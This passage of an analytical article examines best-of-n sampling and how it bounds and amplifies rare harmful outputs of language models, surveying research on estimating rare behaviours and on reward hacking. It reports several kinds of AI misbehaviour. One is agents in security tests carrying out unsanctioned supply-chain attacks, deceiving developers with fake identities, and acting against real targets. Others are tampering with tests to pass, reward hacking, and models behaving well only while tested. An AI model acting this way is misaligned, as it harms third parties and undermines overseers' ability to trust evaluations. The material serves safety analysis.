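The bound can be useful even when p is unknown, because many decisions are comparisons. A developer considering a change from 10 drafts to 100 knows that the ceiling on the probability of harm rises by at most a factor of ten, whatever p is and whatever counts as harm. The alternative may be to train the model harder on the same scorer, where a KL penalty gives no comparable limit. If the base model is already in use, the developer can use the factor of n to judge how much worse the new system could be.

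The opposing argument is that a multiple of an unknown number is still unknown. Best-of-100 makes a harmful output at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base model, but this can hold whether the resulting chance of harm is one in a billion or nearly 100%. A company that already runs a model has accepted its risk, but perhaps without ever estimating it.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the base model has a track record. If a model has answered 100 million similar requests without anyone losing backups, and the company would have heard about any loss, those requests amount to a very large test with no failures. The rule of three then puts p below about three in 100 million, and the probability of harm after best-of-100 below about three in a million. A newly trained model has no such record, so there is no comparable limit on p to multiply by 100.

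## How likely are harmful outputs under the base model, and can that be measured?

Without a track record, researchers have to estimate the base probability p by reasoning about how developers made the model or by measuring it. Such reasoning suggests that p is tiny for a model that only imitates human writing, but it is much less informative about the models that companies deploy now. Plain sampling can easily measure p when harmful outputs are common. When they are rare, other methods can estimate p from far fewer draws, though researchers have so far tested these methods mostly on very small models.

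### What a model of human writing would do

The case for a tiny p starts from the training text. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and most people who answer a question about disk space explain how to clear temporary files. Very few want to destroy the asker's backups. A plan for a catastrophe seems even rarer because it takes many unusual steps. If a plan needs 20 of them, and a typical writer takes each one with probability one in ten, the whole plan turns up once in 10^20 texts, so a billion drafts would almost never include it.

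But this multiplication treats the steps as independent, and a writer who has taken the first ten steps of a destructive plan will probably take the eleventh. If one writer in a million has such a plan in mind and carries it through, p is about one in a million whether the plan has 20 steps or 200. The base model in Cohen and colleagues' experiment showed a harmless version of this effect when it predicted more silence after a few silent turns.

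So p depends on which characters a model might imitate. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers a base distribution that comes from a model of human text, with a prompt saying that the author is a good person who wants to accomplish some task. A single draw is then about as safe and capable as a person. It is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Even with this prompt, the model may imitate someone who wrongly believes he is good.

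A user can ask for more capable outputs by describing the author as extremely capable. Jermyn's example is a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. He sees this as a general problem with giving people more capability. Such a prompt also changes the base distribution, and the factor-of-n bound doesn't limit that change.

Drawing many samples adds another danger. The best draft might imitate a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a real biologist having the best insight of her life, but it might also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and brilliant biologist. Jermyn expects such deceptive characters to become more likely as selection reaches further into the improbable outputs of the base distribution.

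For example, suppose that in one draft out of 100 million, a model imitates a human and solves a given problem. In one draft out of a million, it imitates a deceptive AI that always solves the problem. The deceptive AI then accounts for 99% of correct solutions, so a program that kept drawing drafts until a checker accepted one would return the deceptive AI's work 99% of the time. Best-of-100 with the same checker would return it on at most one request in 10,000, but would fail to solve the problem on nearly all the others.

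If the human characters solved the problem in one draft out of 1,000 instead, the deceptive character would account for only 0.1% of the solutions. Jermyn's worry is therefore strongest for tasks that people can hardly do. He concludes more broadly that selection adds danger to the extent that it adds capability. He also thinks selection is inefficient, because 100 times the computation adds at most about 6.6 bits of optimization, and he expects a larger model to be a better use of the money.

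One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training distribution really is safe and the task needs little filtering, and that nobody proposed them to make generative models safer. In another reply, a commenter played down the trade-off between filtering and safety and put more weight on training distributions that were unsafe to begin with, which in the terms used here means that p matters more than n. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid the extra computation.

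A commenter also pointed out that the guarantee depends on a limit to the hidden cost of each action, and Jermyn agreed that useful limits may not exist. When no cost is negative, the bound on expected cost requires only a finite average, but a single extreme outcome can dominate that average. A plan that does $10 trillion of damage and turns up once in a billion draws adds $10,000 to the expected cost of each draw, yet a test of a few million draws would almost certainly miss it.

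One commenter also proposed raising capability gradually by feeding the model's outputs back into its training, so that its idea of a pretty good biologist improves over time. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for a superhuman biologist, but not very comforting, because a gradual path might also lead from a median human to a very dangerous model.

### What reinforcement learning does to p

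Jermyn's argument is about models of human text, but developers usually train such models further with reinforcement learning before deploying them. This training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the rarity of a behavior among human writers becomes a poor guide to how often the model will produce it.

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model passes a programming task's tests by overwriting the test file in one attempt in a million. If training rewards this as a success, the finished model might do it in one attempt in ten. Best-of-n selection from the finished model then starts from p = 0.1. The factor-of-n bound compares the selected distribution with the finished model, so it doesn't limit an increase that happened during training.

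Training can also make harm rarer. Developers penalize the harmful replies they recognize, and a model that has learned to refuse may write a given dangerous text far less often than a model that only imitates human writing. Training lowers the probability of harm that the scorer penalizes and raises the probability of harm that it rewards. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger for a given harm, so somebody has to test the finished model.

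### Agents that attacked in 6% and 29% of runs

For an AI agent, which works through a task over many steps with software tools, one output is a whole run. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. The testers prompted Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing Astra did reached a real system. The testers also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

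In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

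With rates this high, the exact ceiling for best-of-n rises quickly:

| Model | One run | Best-of-4 ceiling | Best-of-16 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 75% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 23% | 65% |

Even GPT-5.5's result of zero is only limited evidence of safety. If it came from 100 runs, the rule of three would still allow a rate of about 3%, and best-of-16 could then return an attack up to 38% of the time.

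Selection reaches these ceilings only if the scorer always ranks attacking runs above the others. Suppose the scorer checks only whether the agent solved the exercise, and that every attacking run solves it but only 30% of the others do. Attacks then make up 58% of the successful runs, so best-of-16 returns an attacking run 58% of the time. If attacking runs succeed as often as the others, the rate stays at 29%. A scorer that always ranked attacking runs last would reduce it to about three in a billion.

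A scorer that looks only at the final result may well favor runs that broke the rules. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

These calculations assume that the discarded runs do no harm, which is true in a simulation or on a test copy of a server. But an agent with access to live systems does its damage during the run, before the scorer evaluates the output, so best-of-n has the same risk as releasing all n outputs. If a program launched 16 live runs at Astra's measured rate, at least one attack would happen 99.6% of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

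AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled. The 8% rate combines several models, so Mythos 5's own rate was probably higher.

Both sets of figures apply only to AISI's own tests. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was not real. But its review of the transcripts suggests Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally.

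OpenAI's tests put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, against 0% for Astra. OpenAI also says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both orderings can be correct, because p depends on the prompts as well as the model. Treating 0% as Astra's base probability would give a ceiling of zero for every n, and AISI's scenarios show that ceiling could be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

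The classifiers that AISI switched off should make attacks less common in ordinary use. If they stopped 99 attacks in 100 and let all other runs through, about 0.29% of runs would contain an attack that got past them. The ceiling for best-of-16 would then be about 4.6%, which is much lower than without the classifiers but still too high for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day.

### Estimating probabilities that sampling cannot reach

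A few hundred runs are enough to measure a rate of 6%, but a rate of one in a billion would take billions of draws. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, set out to estimate such rates with much less computation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the problem *low probability estimation*. Given a model M, a distribution D over its inputs, and a test C that returns 1 or 0 for any output, the task is to estimate

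P(C(M(x)) = 1), for an input x that comes from D

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model always returns its most likely next token, so only the input is random. Their probability is therefore an average over prompts, whereas the base probability in the factor-of-n bound usually comes from random draws for one prompt. Best-of-n would have no effect on their model, since all n outputs would be identical. Estimating either probability is still the same mathematical problem, because the random numbers used for sampling can count as part of the input.

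The experiments used three small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of random English words, in which each token is independent of the others. The "rare output" was a particular next token. The true probabilities came from running the models on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion). The test set was 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and each estimation method could make only 2^16 model calls (65,536). With that many calls, plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of seeing a token whose probability is one in ten million even once.

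Two of their methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose an input that triggers the output has a probability of 10^−8 under D and 10% under the altered distribution. Each time it appears, it counts as one ten-millionth of a hit, the ratio of the two probabilities. It appears in a tenth of the draws, so the average is the correct 10^−8.

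A good altered distribution is hard to find. The first method uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the model's output. It makes tokens that help produce the target token more likely, treating each position separately. The second method changes one token at a time in a random walk that favors inputs with a high score for the target token. Its steps come from an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts, and it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

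The other two methods use the model's internal activations and do not need to find an input that triggers the rare output. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) records the last set of activations for each sampled input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that pushes the model toward the target token. QLD then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and calculates what fraction of them would produce the token. A sorting trick greatly reduces the computation this takes. Combining the parts this way is valid only if they are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to calculate the chance that the gap closes.

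Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than always guessing the best constant. The first importance sampling method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results also varied a good deal among the eight distributions.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling works only if the search finds a triggering input. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only after an event that has never happened, like the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, could pose a similar problem. A good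 estimate could also help prevent harm, because developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability.

### Which errors matter for the bound

Wu and Hilton compared methods using a penalty that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. This asymmetry suits the factor-of-n bound, because an overestimate of p makes the ceiling np looser than necessary, whereas an underestimate makes it invalid. If the true p is 10^−7 and the estimate is 10^−9, a developer would put the ceiling for best-of-100 at one in 10 million when it is one in 100,000.

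An estimate of zero is the worst kind of underestimate, because it makes the bound zero for every n. Wu and Hilton's penalty for a zero estimate is infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this correction requires the probabilities the methods are supposed to find. A developer wouldn't have them in practice.

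Their replacement penalty stays finite at zero and has an adjustable parameter α. It treats over- and underestimates about equally at α = 1.5 and penalizes underestimates more as α rises. As with Wu and Hilton's penalty, a method does best by reporting the true probability.

Parulekar and Liu also developed an estimator based on *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a sequence of fairly common ones. If a tenth of samples pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through eight thresholds, the probability of passing all eight is 10^−8. A program can estimate each fraction from perhaps a thousand samples.

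The score is the target token's margin over its closest competitor, which is negative until the target token ranks first. At each stage the program discards the samples with the lowest margins and copies the rest. It then moves the copies at random so that they don't stay identical, rejecting any move that falls back below the threshold. Parulekar and Liu apply this to the activations instead of the text, which avoids the search for a triggering input. They have to assume a shape for the distribution of activations, and they use one with heavier tails than a bell curve. In their tuning runs, a bell curve gave a typical penalty about five times as high.

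On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method beat every older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the penalty fell mainly on underestimates, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often returned zero for those tokens.

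QLD usually overestimates, which is the safer bias for the factor-of-n bound, but that guarantees nothing about any single estimate. A test of m draws that finds no harmful outputs, by contrast, limits p with a known level of confidence. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low when the assumed distribution had the wrong tails. A developer could multiply an estimate by a safety margin of 10 or 100, but the right margin depends on the size of the errors, which nobody can measure for outputs whose true probability is unknown. Even in the benchmark, a token with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its "true" probability is itself a rough estimate.

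### From single tokens to whole replies

The benchmark differs greatly from the harms that motivate it. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. Dangerous outputs are more likely to involve long texts or sequences of actions. The largest model in the benchmark also has only four layers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the probability that a whole reply sampled for a fixed query is harmful, which is p for a single prompt. As Parulekar and Liu describe the method, it alters the model's activations to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful replies, then uses importance sampling to correct back to the original model. This needs far fewer samples than plain sampling. If the unsafe version deletes backups in only one way, the estimate will probably miss the probability of other ways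 of deleting them.

Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), try to predict how risk grows from a small test to a large deployment. As Parulekar and Liu summarize it, the method measures, for each test query, how likely the model is to produce the target behavior in repeated draws. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the risk at a larger scale.

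This kind of forecast is useful for best-of-n because some queries can be much more likely than average to produce a harmful reply. Suppose the highest probability of a harmful reply among 1,000 test queries is one in a million, and that it has been rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. If the trend continues, the worst of a million queries has a probability of one in 1,000. Best-of-100 could then return a harmful reply to that query up to 9.5% of the time. The forecast fails if the real queries include a kind that the test queries don't, such as jailbreaks.

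### Harm that evaluators do not recognize

All of these methods need a test for whether an output is harmful, and they count any harm the test misses as harmless. Wu and Hilton suggest that a formal test can cover fairly vague harms. For example, a program could estimate how often a model writes buggy code by asking GPT-4 whether each piece of code contains a bug. The result is the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, which may differ from the probability of a bug because GPT-4 can be wrong.

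Suppose a judge flags every disk-cleaning script that contains a command to delete backup files, and one script in a million contains one. Another one in 10,000 changes a setting so that the backup software discards all its old copies, which the judge doesn't recognize as harmful. Even a perfect estimator that relies on this judge would put p at one in a million, which gives a ceiling of one in 10,000 for best-of-100. The real p is about 100 times as high, so the real ceiling is about 1%.

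Selection can widen this gap. A careful developer would use the same judge to give every flagged script the lowest possible score, so best-of-100 would almost never return one. Destructive scripts that the judge misses would keep their high scores for freeing a lot of space, and selection would amplify them by nearly the full factor of 100. A monitor based on the same judge would then show almost no lost backups, while about one request in 100 destroyed them. Reinforcement learning with the same judge would affect the base model similarly, because it would mainly remove the harm that the judge detects.

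Better judges fix this, as do people who look for problems nobody has listed, but more samples and better estimators don't. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its tests of Astra and believes the method can scale up. It also says a full assessment requires spotting failures that earlier models never showed, which it calls "an urgent and open technical question".

The probability of harmful outputs is even harder to measure for a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior over a distribution wide enough to give every input the model could meet in deployment a nonzero probability. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident. But if inputs that look unmistakably like real deployment have a probability of 10^−30 under that distribution, a model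 that always misbehaves on exactly those inputs has a p of 10^−30. An estimator would have to distinguish that from zero, and the benchmark tests go down only to 10^−9.

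## What happens to the guarantee as n becomes very large?

If a single draw produces a harmful output with probability p, best-of-n selection returns one with probability at most np. This bound reaches 1 when n equals 1/p, so it gives no guarantee for larger n. With enough draws, a harmful output will almost certainly appear among the samples, however rare it is, and whether it is selected depends on how the scorer ranks the outputs.

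### Saturation near 1/p draws

For independent draws, the exact upper limit on the chance of selecting a harmful output is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single draw is harmful. This limit is below np, but it still approaches 100% as n grows, so it gives little protection when n is very large. For small p, the limit is about 1% at n = 0.01/p. At n = 1/p it is about 63%, because the chance that no draw is harmful is about 1/e, or 37%. It reaches about 95% at n = 3/p and 99% at n = 4.6/p, so raising n about 460-fold moves it from 1% to 99%.

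Rare useful answers become findable at about the same n as equally rare harmful ones. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the scorer ranks the correct answer highest, best-of-n needs on the order of 1/Δ draws to return it reliably, where Δ is the gap in probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. A majority vote among the drafts needs on the order of 1/Δ². The proof for best-of-n would also apply to a harmful answer that the scorer ranks first. A developer who raises n until the model finds a solution that appears once in 10,000 draws will therefore also find any harmful output that is as common and ranks higher.

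When p is unknown, raising n brings the ceiling close to 100% for more of its plausible values. For the developer who spread belief evenly over the nine orders of magnitude from 10^−12 to 10^−3, the average exact ceiling rises from 3.8% at n = 1,000 to 36% at a million and 69% at a billion. In this range, each tenfold increase in n adds about 11 percentage points, because it brings the ceiling close to 100% for one more of the nine orders of magnitude.

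### Selection measured in bits

Picking one draft out of n takes log₂ n yes-or-no choices, so best-of-n applies at most log₂ n bits of selection. That is about 10 bits for 1,000 draws, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. On the same scale, an output with base probability p is log₂(1/p) bits rare, so a one-in-a-million output is about 20 bits rare.

In bits, the bound is a subtraction. A one-in-a-million output has about 20 bits of surprisal, and best-of-1,000 can make up at most about 10 of them, so it returns that output with probability at most about 2^−10, or one in 1,000. Each doubling of n removes one more bit from the difference. When the difference reaches zero, the bound equals 1 and no longer limits the probability.

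A million draws give the scorer only about 20 bits of control. Freely choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the scorer has about as much control as if it chose one token and a small part of the next.

Each extra bit doubles the cost, which limits n in practice, but less than one might hope. With drafts of 2,048 tokens and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a million drafts cost about $2,000 and a billion cost about $2 million, before any scoring. A company might well pay $2,000 for the answer to an important problem, and with a million drafts the bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million harm reaches 1, so it no longer limits that harm.

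### Is a tiny q the same as a short output?

One critic of quantilizers has argued that very strong selection amounts to a familiar kind of restricted optimizer. Let q be 2^−b, where b is the number of bits of selection. The critic claims that, on any goal, a quantilizer with this q performs about as well as an agent that picks the best strategy it can write down in b bits, if either one is allowed a fixed number of extra bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so the critic counted quantilizers as a failure.

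The proof has two halves:

1. The quantilizer does at least as well as the short-output optimizer. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) strategies of at most b bits, so the best of them makes up at least one part in 2^(b+1) of the short strategies. If short strategies hold a fair share of the base distribution, a quantilizer with q slightly below that share must return this strategy or one that scores at least as well.
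2. The short-output optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A fixed pseudorandom program can list samples from the base distribution in a set order. One of roughly the first 2^b samples will probably be in the top 2^−b by score, and giving its position in the list takes about b bits. The optimizer needs only a few more bits to name the program and add the instruction "carry out sample number m".

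The second half holds for any base distribution that a program can sample from. For a language model, the program is the model itself, so the instruction is short only if the optimizer can refer to an existing copy of the model.

The first half fails for language models because it assumes that strategies with short descriptions are also common. That is true if the base distribution picks strings of bits at random, but the length of a command doesn't determine how often a language model writes it. A command that erases a whole disk may take only ten characters, or 80 bits. A model asked to free disk space might write that command once in a million draws, making it 20 bits rare, or once in 10^300, making it about 1,000 bits rare.

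The argument works if it uses an output's rarity instead of its length. If an output has a base probability of at least q, then everything a q-quantilizer returns scores at least as high as that output, because the higher-scoring outputs either fill the top q fraction of the base distribution or leave room that this output fills. A q-quantilizer therefore does at least as well as an optimizer restricted to outputs with base probability q or more. A one-line plan can still be out of reach if almost no human writer would produce it.

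The fixed number of extra bits is also a problem at realistic values of n. If naming the program and the instruction takes only 20 bits, the comparison is loose by a factor of about a million in q. It may still be informative when q is 2^−1,000, but no computer could draw 2^1,000 samples. For selection among a thousand or a million drafts, the argument establishes little.

### Which output wins

At large n, how close a scorer comes to the ceiling depends on which outputs it ranks highest and how rare each of them is.

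Suppose a company wants a program that solves a hard scheduling problem. One draft in a million tampers with the test to get a passing result, and one in a billion solves the problem. The scorer ranks real solutions first, tampering second and everything else below. Best-of-n then returns a tampering draft whenever the batch contains one and no real solution.

| Draws | Tampering | Real solution | Anything else |
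|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10 million | 99% | 1% | 0.0045% |
| 100 million | 90% | 9.5% | practically 0 |
| 1 billion | 37% | 63% | practically 0 |
| 10 billion | 0.0045% | 99.995% | practically 0 |

Even though the scorer ranks the outputs correctly, the company will probably get the tampering for any n between about a million and a billion. The risk peaks at 99.2%, when n is about 6.9 million. Increasing n eventually fixes the problem, but only at more than 100 times that value. If the scorer ranked the tampering above the real solution, increasing n would never fix it.

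When solutions are more common, there is a good range for n. Suppose one draft in 1,000 solves the problem, while one in a million tampers with the test and outranks any solution. Best-of-5,000 then returns a solution 98.8% of the time and tampering 0.5% of the time, but best-of-a-million returns tampering 63% of the time. The good range is well above 1,000 and well below a million, but a developer who doesn't know how rare the tampering is can't tell where that range ends.

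As n grows without limit, best-of-n returns the highest-scoring output the model can produce. It becomes the exhaustive search it was meant to avoid, and a harmful output's low probability no longer keeps it from being selected.

### Two competing tails

In that example every kind of output has a fixed rank, but real scorers give some wrong answers higher scores than some correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* models best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring wrong answer in a batch and the highest-scoring correct one. If a group's scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). The averages decide which group wins when n is small, but when n is large, the group with the larger spread wins, even if its average is lower.

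For bell curves, this gives four patterns:

| Average score of wrong answers | Spread of wrong answers | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| lower | smaller | rises toward 100% |
| higher | smaller | falls, then recovers |
| lower | larger | rises, then falls toward zero |
| higher | larger | falls toward zero |

The third pattern is reward hacking, the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022. The paper estimates the turning point by setting the two expected maxima equal, which gives

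n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. This estimate is extremely sensitive to its inputs. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. If the averages differ by 2 instead, n* is about 4.5 billion.

More draws also help less than they would with a perfect scorer. A perfect scorer fails only when no draft is correct, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with n. With an imperfect scorer, the failure rate falls only about as fast as a power of n, even in the favorable case where correct answers have the larger spread. If their spread is 20% larger, the power is about −0.44, so a hundredfold increase in n cuts the failure rate by a factor of about eight, ignoring some corrections that change more slowly.

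The same calculation works for rare harm. Suppose one script in a million deletes the backups, and the scores of these scripts have the same average as the others but twice the standard deviation. At a million draws the exact ceiling is 63%, but best-of-n returns a destructive script only about 0.8% of the time, because the best of the harmless scripts usually outscores any harmful ones. The rate is about 20% at 100 million draws and 69% at a billion. If a scorer only loosely favors harm, harmful outputs may therefore not dominate until n is far beyond 1/p. But these estimates assume the bell curve is accurate for scores nobody has observed, so they can't replace the ceiling.

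### What happened at n = 8,192

To test the theory, its developers took 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with the problems drawn from mathematics and coding benchmarks. They scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-n 1,000 times for each value of n, up to 8,192.

Overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 with each of four reward models. From n = 32 to n = 8,192, it rose from 31.5% to 34.3% with the weakest model and from 33.5% to 39.5% with the strongest. On the problems that showed reward hacking, accuracy with the weakest model fell from 19.0% to 5.7%. Some of that fall is expected, because problems were put in this group if selection lowered accuracy on them.

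The numbers at n = 8,192 also depend on very few answers. Each simulated batch was drawn from the same 10,000 stored answers, so more than half of the batches contained the top-scoring answer and selected it. If that answer was wrong, most of the simulated selections were wrong.

On 71% of the problems, the wrong answers had a lower average score and a larger spread than the correct answers, which in theory leads to reward hacking. Yet overall accuracy kept rising. Either the turning point for many of these problems is beyond n = 8,192, or bell curves are a poor fit for the highest scores.

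The paper also proposes a warning sign that can be used without knowing the correct answers. A program fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores of the drafts so far and assumes the one with the higher average represents the correct answers. Once there are at least 32 drafts, the program stops drawing more if the other curve is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the current number of drafts. With the weakest reward model, this raised accuracy at n = 8,192 from 5.7% to 11.6% on the reward-hacking problems and from 34.3% to 35.0% overall, while using about a third fewer drafts. With the strongest model, overall accuracy hardly changed.

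This rule can catch common mistakes but not rare harmful outputs. A type of output with a one-in-a-million probability will usually be missing from the few thousand scores the program uses, so it can't influence the fitted curves. By the time such an output appears with a high score, best-of-n has already selected it.

### Errors that grow with n

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured how often selection returns an unacceptable answer that the scorer accepts. They had a small language model continue movie reviews and used a separate sentiment classifier to determine which continuations were positive enough to be acceptable. Out of 1,000 prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32 drafts, while the average quality of the answers improved.

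False acceptances doubled, although the bound allowed a 32-fold increase and hence any rate up to 100%. They were common to begin with, and acceptable drafts often outscored unacceptable ones. Rho and Lee prove that when the model hardly ever writes an acceptable answer to a prompt, false acceptances increase with n until n is large enough for acceptable answers to appear. The scheduling example has the same pattern.

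Their remedy is to raise the passing score as n grows, from 0.26 for 4 drafts to 0.75 for 32, so that a batch of bad drafts is no more likely to pass than a single bad draft. The program checks for a passing draft after each small batch and can decline to answer if none passes. With two batches of 16, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, and average quality dropped only slightly. A higher passing score can't stop a harmful output that scores above every threshold, such as the backup-deleting script under the gigabyte scorer.

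Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss from an imperfect scorer by two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows in proportion to √n·ε, where ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on draws from the base model.

The growing term follows from the factor-of-n bound. Selection can multiply the average squared error by at most n, so it can multiply the typical error by at most √n. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the typical error after selection is at most 0.1 for best-of-100 and at most 1 for best-of-10,000. No error can exceed 1 on this scale, so the quality guarantee becomes uninformative at about 1/ε² draws, just as the harm guarantee does at 1/p.

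They also construct cases in which the loss does grow this way, apart from logarithmic factors. The damage there comes from answers that are improbable under the base model and appear only when n is large.

Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, limits amplification separately from the number of drafts, as a random pick among the top k does. The program draws a batch to set a cutoff score, then draws again and accepts each draft above the cutoff with a probability that rises in proportion to its score. A parameter β controls how selective it is. In the ideal version, no output is amplified by more than about the range of the scores divided by β. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.01, that limit is about 100, whether the budget is 1,000 drafts or a million. In their tests on grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method did not show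 that decline. Choosing the best β requires knowing how large the scorer's errors are, which developers often don't know.

### Letting subsets vote

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports that best-of-n with an imperfect scorer can stay unreliable however large n is. On one math question, the base model was right 30% of the time, and selection never raised this above 80%. On about 175 of 500 math problems, best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time.

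Their method draws n answers, then draws many random subsets of m answers from that batch, with m well below n. It takes the highest-scoring answer in each subset and returns the final answer that wins the most subsets. It beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, base model and reward model. On one set of competition math problems, with n = 128, the gains were 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points.

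The vote also affects rare harm, though the researchers did not study this. With n = 128 and m = 11, the top-scoring draft is in only about 8% of the subsets, so a single overrated draft usually loses the vote. The method returns one of the n answers, so the factor-of-n bound still applies, but saturation comes at a much larger n. If m is the square root of n and the harmless drafts mostly agree on one answer, each subset must contain about 0.7/p drafts for a top-ranked harmful answer to win. When p is one in a million, n must be roughly 500 billion, compared with about a million without the vote.

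Voting suppresses rare correct answers as effectively as rare harmful ones. Rakhsha and colleagues found that using smaller subsets reduced accuracy most on questions where the scorer was good but the base model was weak. Voting also requires answers that a program can count as the same, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. Two disk-cleaning scripts are rarely identical, so a program would first have to group them by what they do.

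### How large n is in practice

Early best-of-n systems used modest values of n. OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions using web searches, picked the best of up to 64 answers. Recent experiments on chat and mathematics mostly use n between 16 and 512, and the simulations with stored answers go up to 8,192.

Searches for computer programs use far more samples. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs for a single contest problem and used the example tests to discard most of them. DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), which looks for new mathematical constructions, needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve (2025), also from DeepMind, needs only thousands. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve feed their best programs back into later prompts, so their sample counts are not values of n in a single round of selection.

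The table gives the exact ceiling for some of these values of n:

| n | Bits of selection | p = 10^−3 | p = 10^−6 | p = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.6% | 0.0016% | 0.0000016% |
| 128 | 7 | 12% | 0.013% | 0.000013% |
| 8,192 | 13 | 99.97% | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 1 million | 20 | 100% | 63% | 0.1% |

For the number of drafts in a typical chat experiment, the bound is useful if a single draft has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. With a million drafts, the bound is 0.1% even for a harm with a one-in-a-billion chance per draft, which is too high if the harm is catastrophic.

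Testing also becomes more expensive as n grows. To keep the ceiling at 1% for best-of-a-million, the rule of three requires 300 million test draws with no harmful outputs. At the price assumed above, that testing would cost about $600,000 for a search that costs $2,000 to run.

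## Does the bound hold for step-by-step search and repeated selection?

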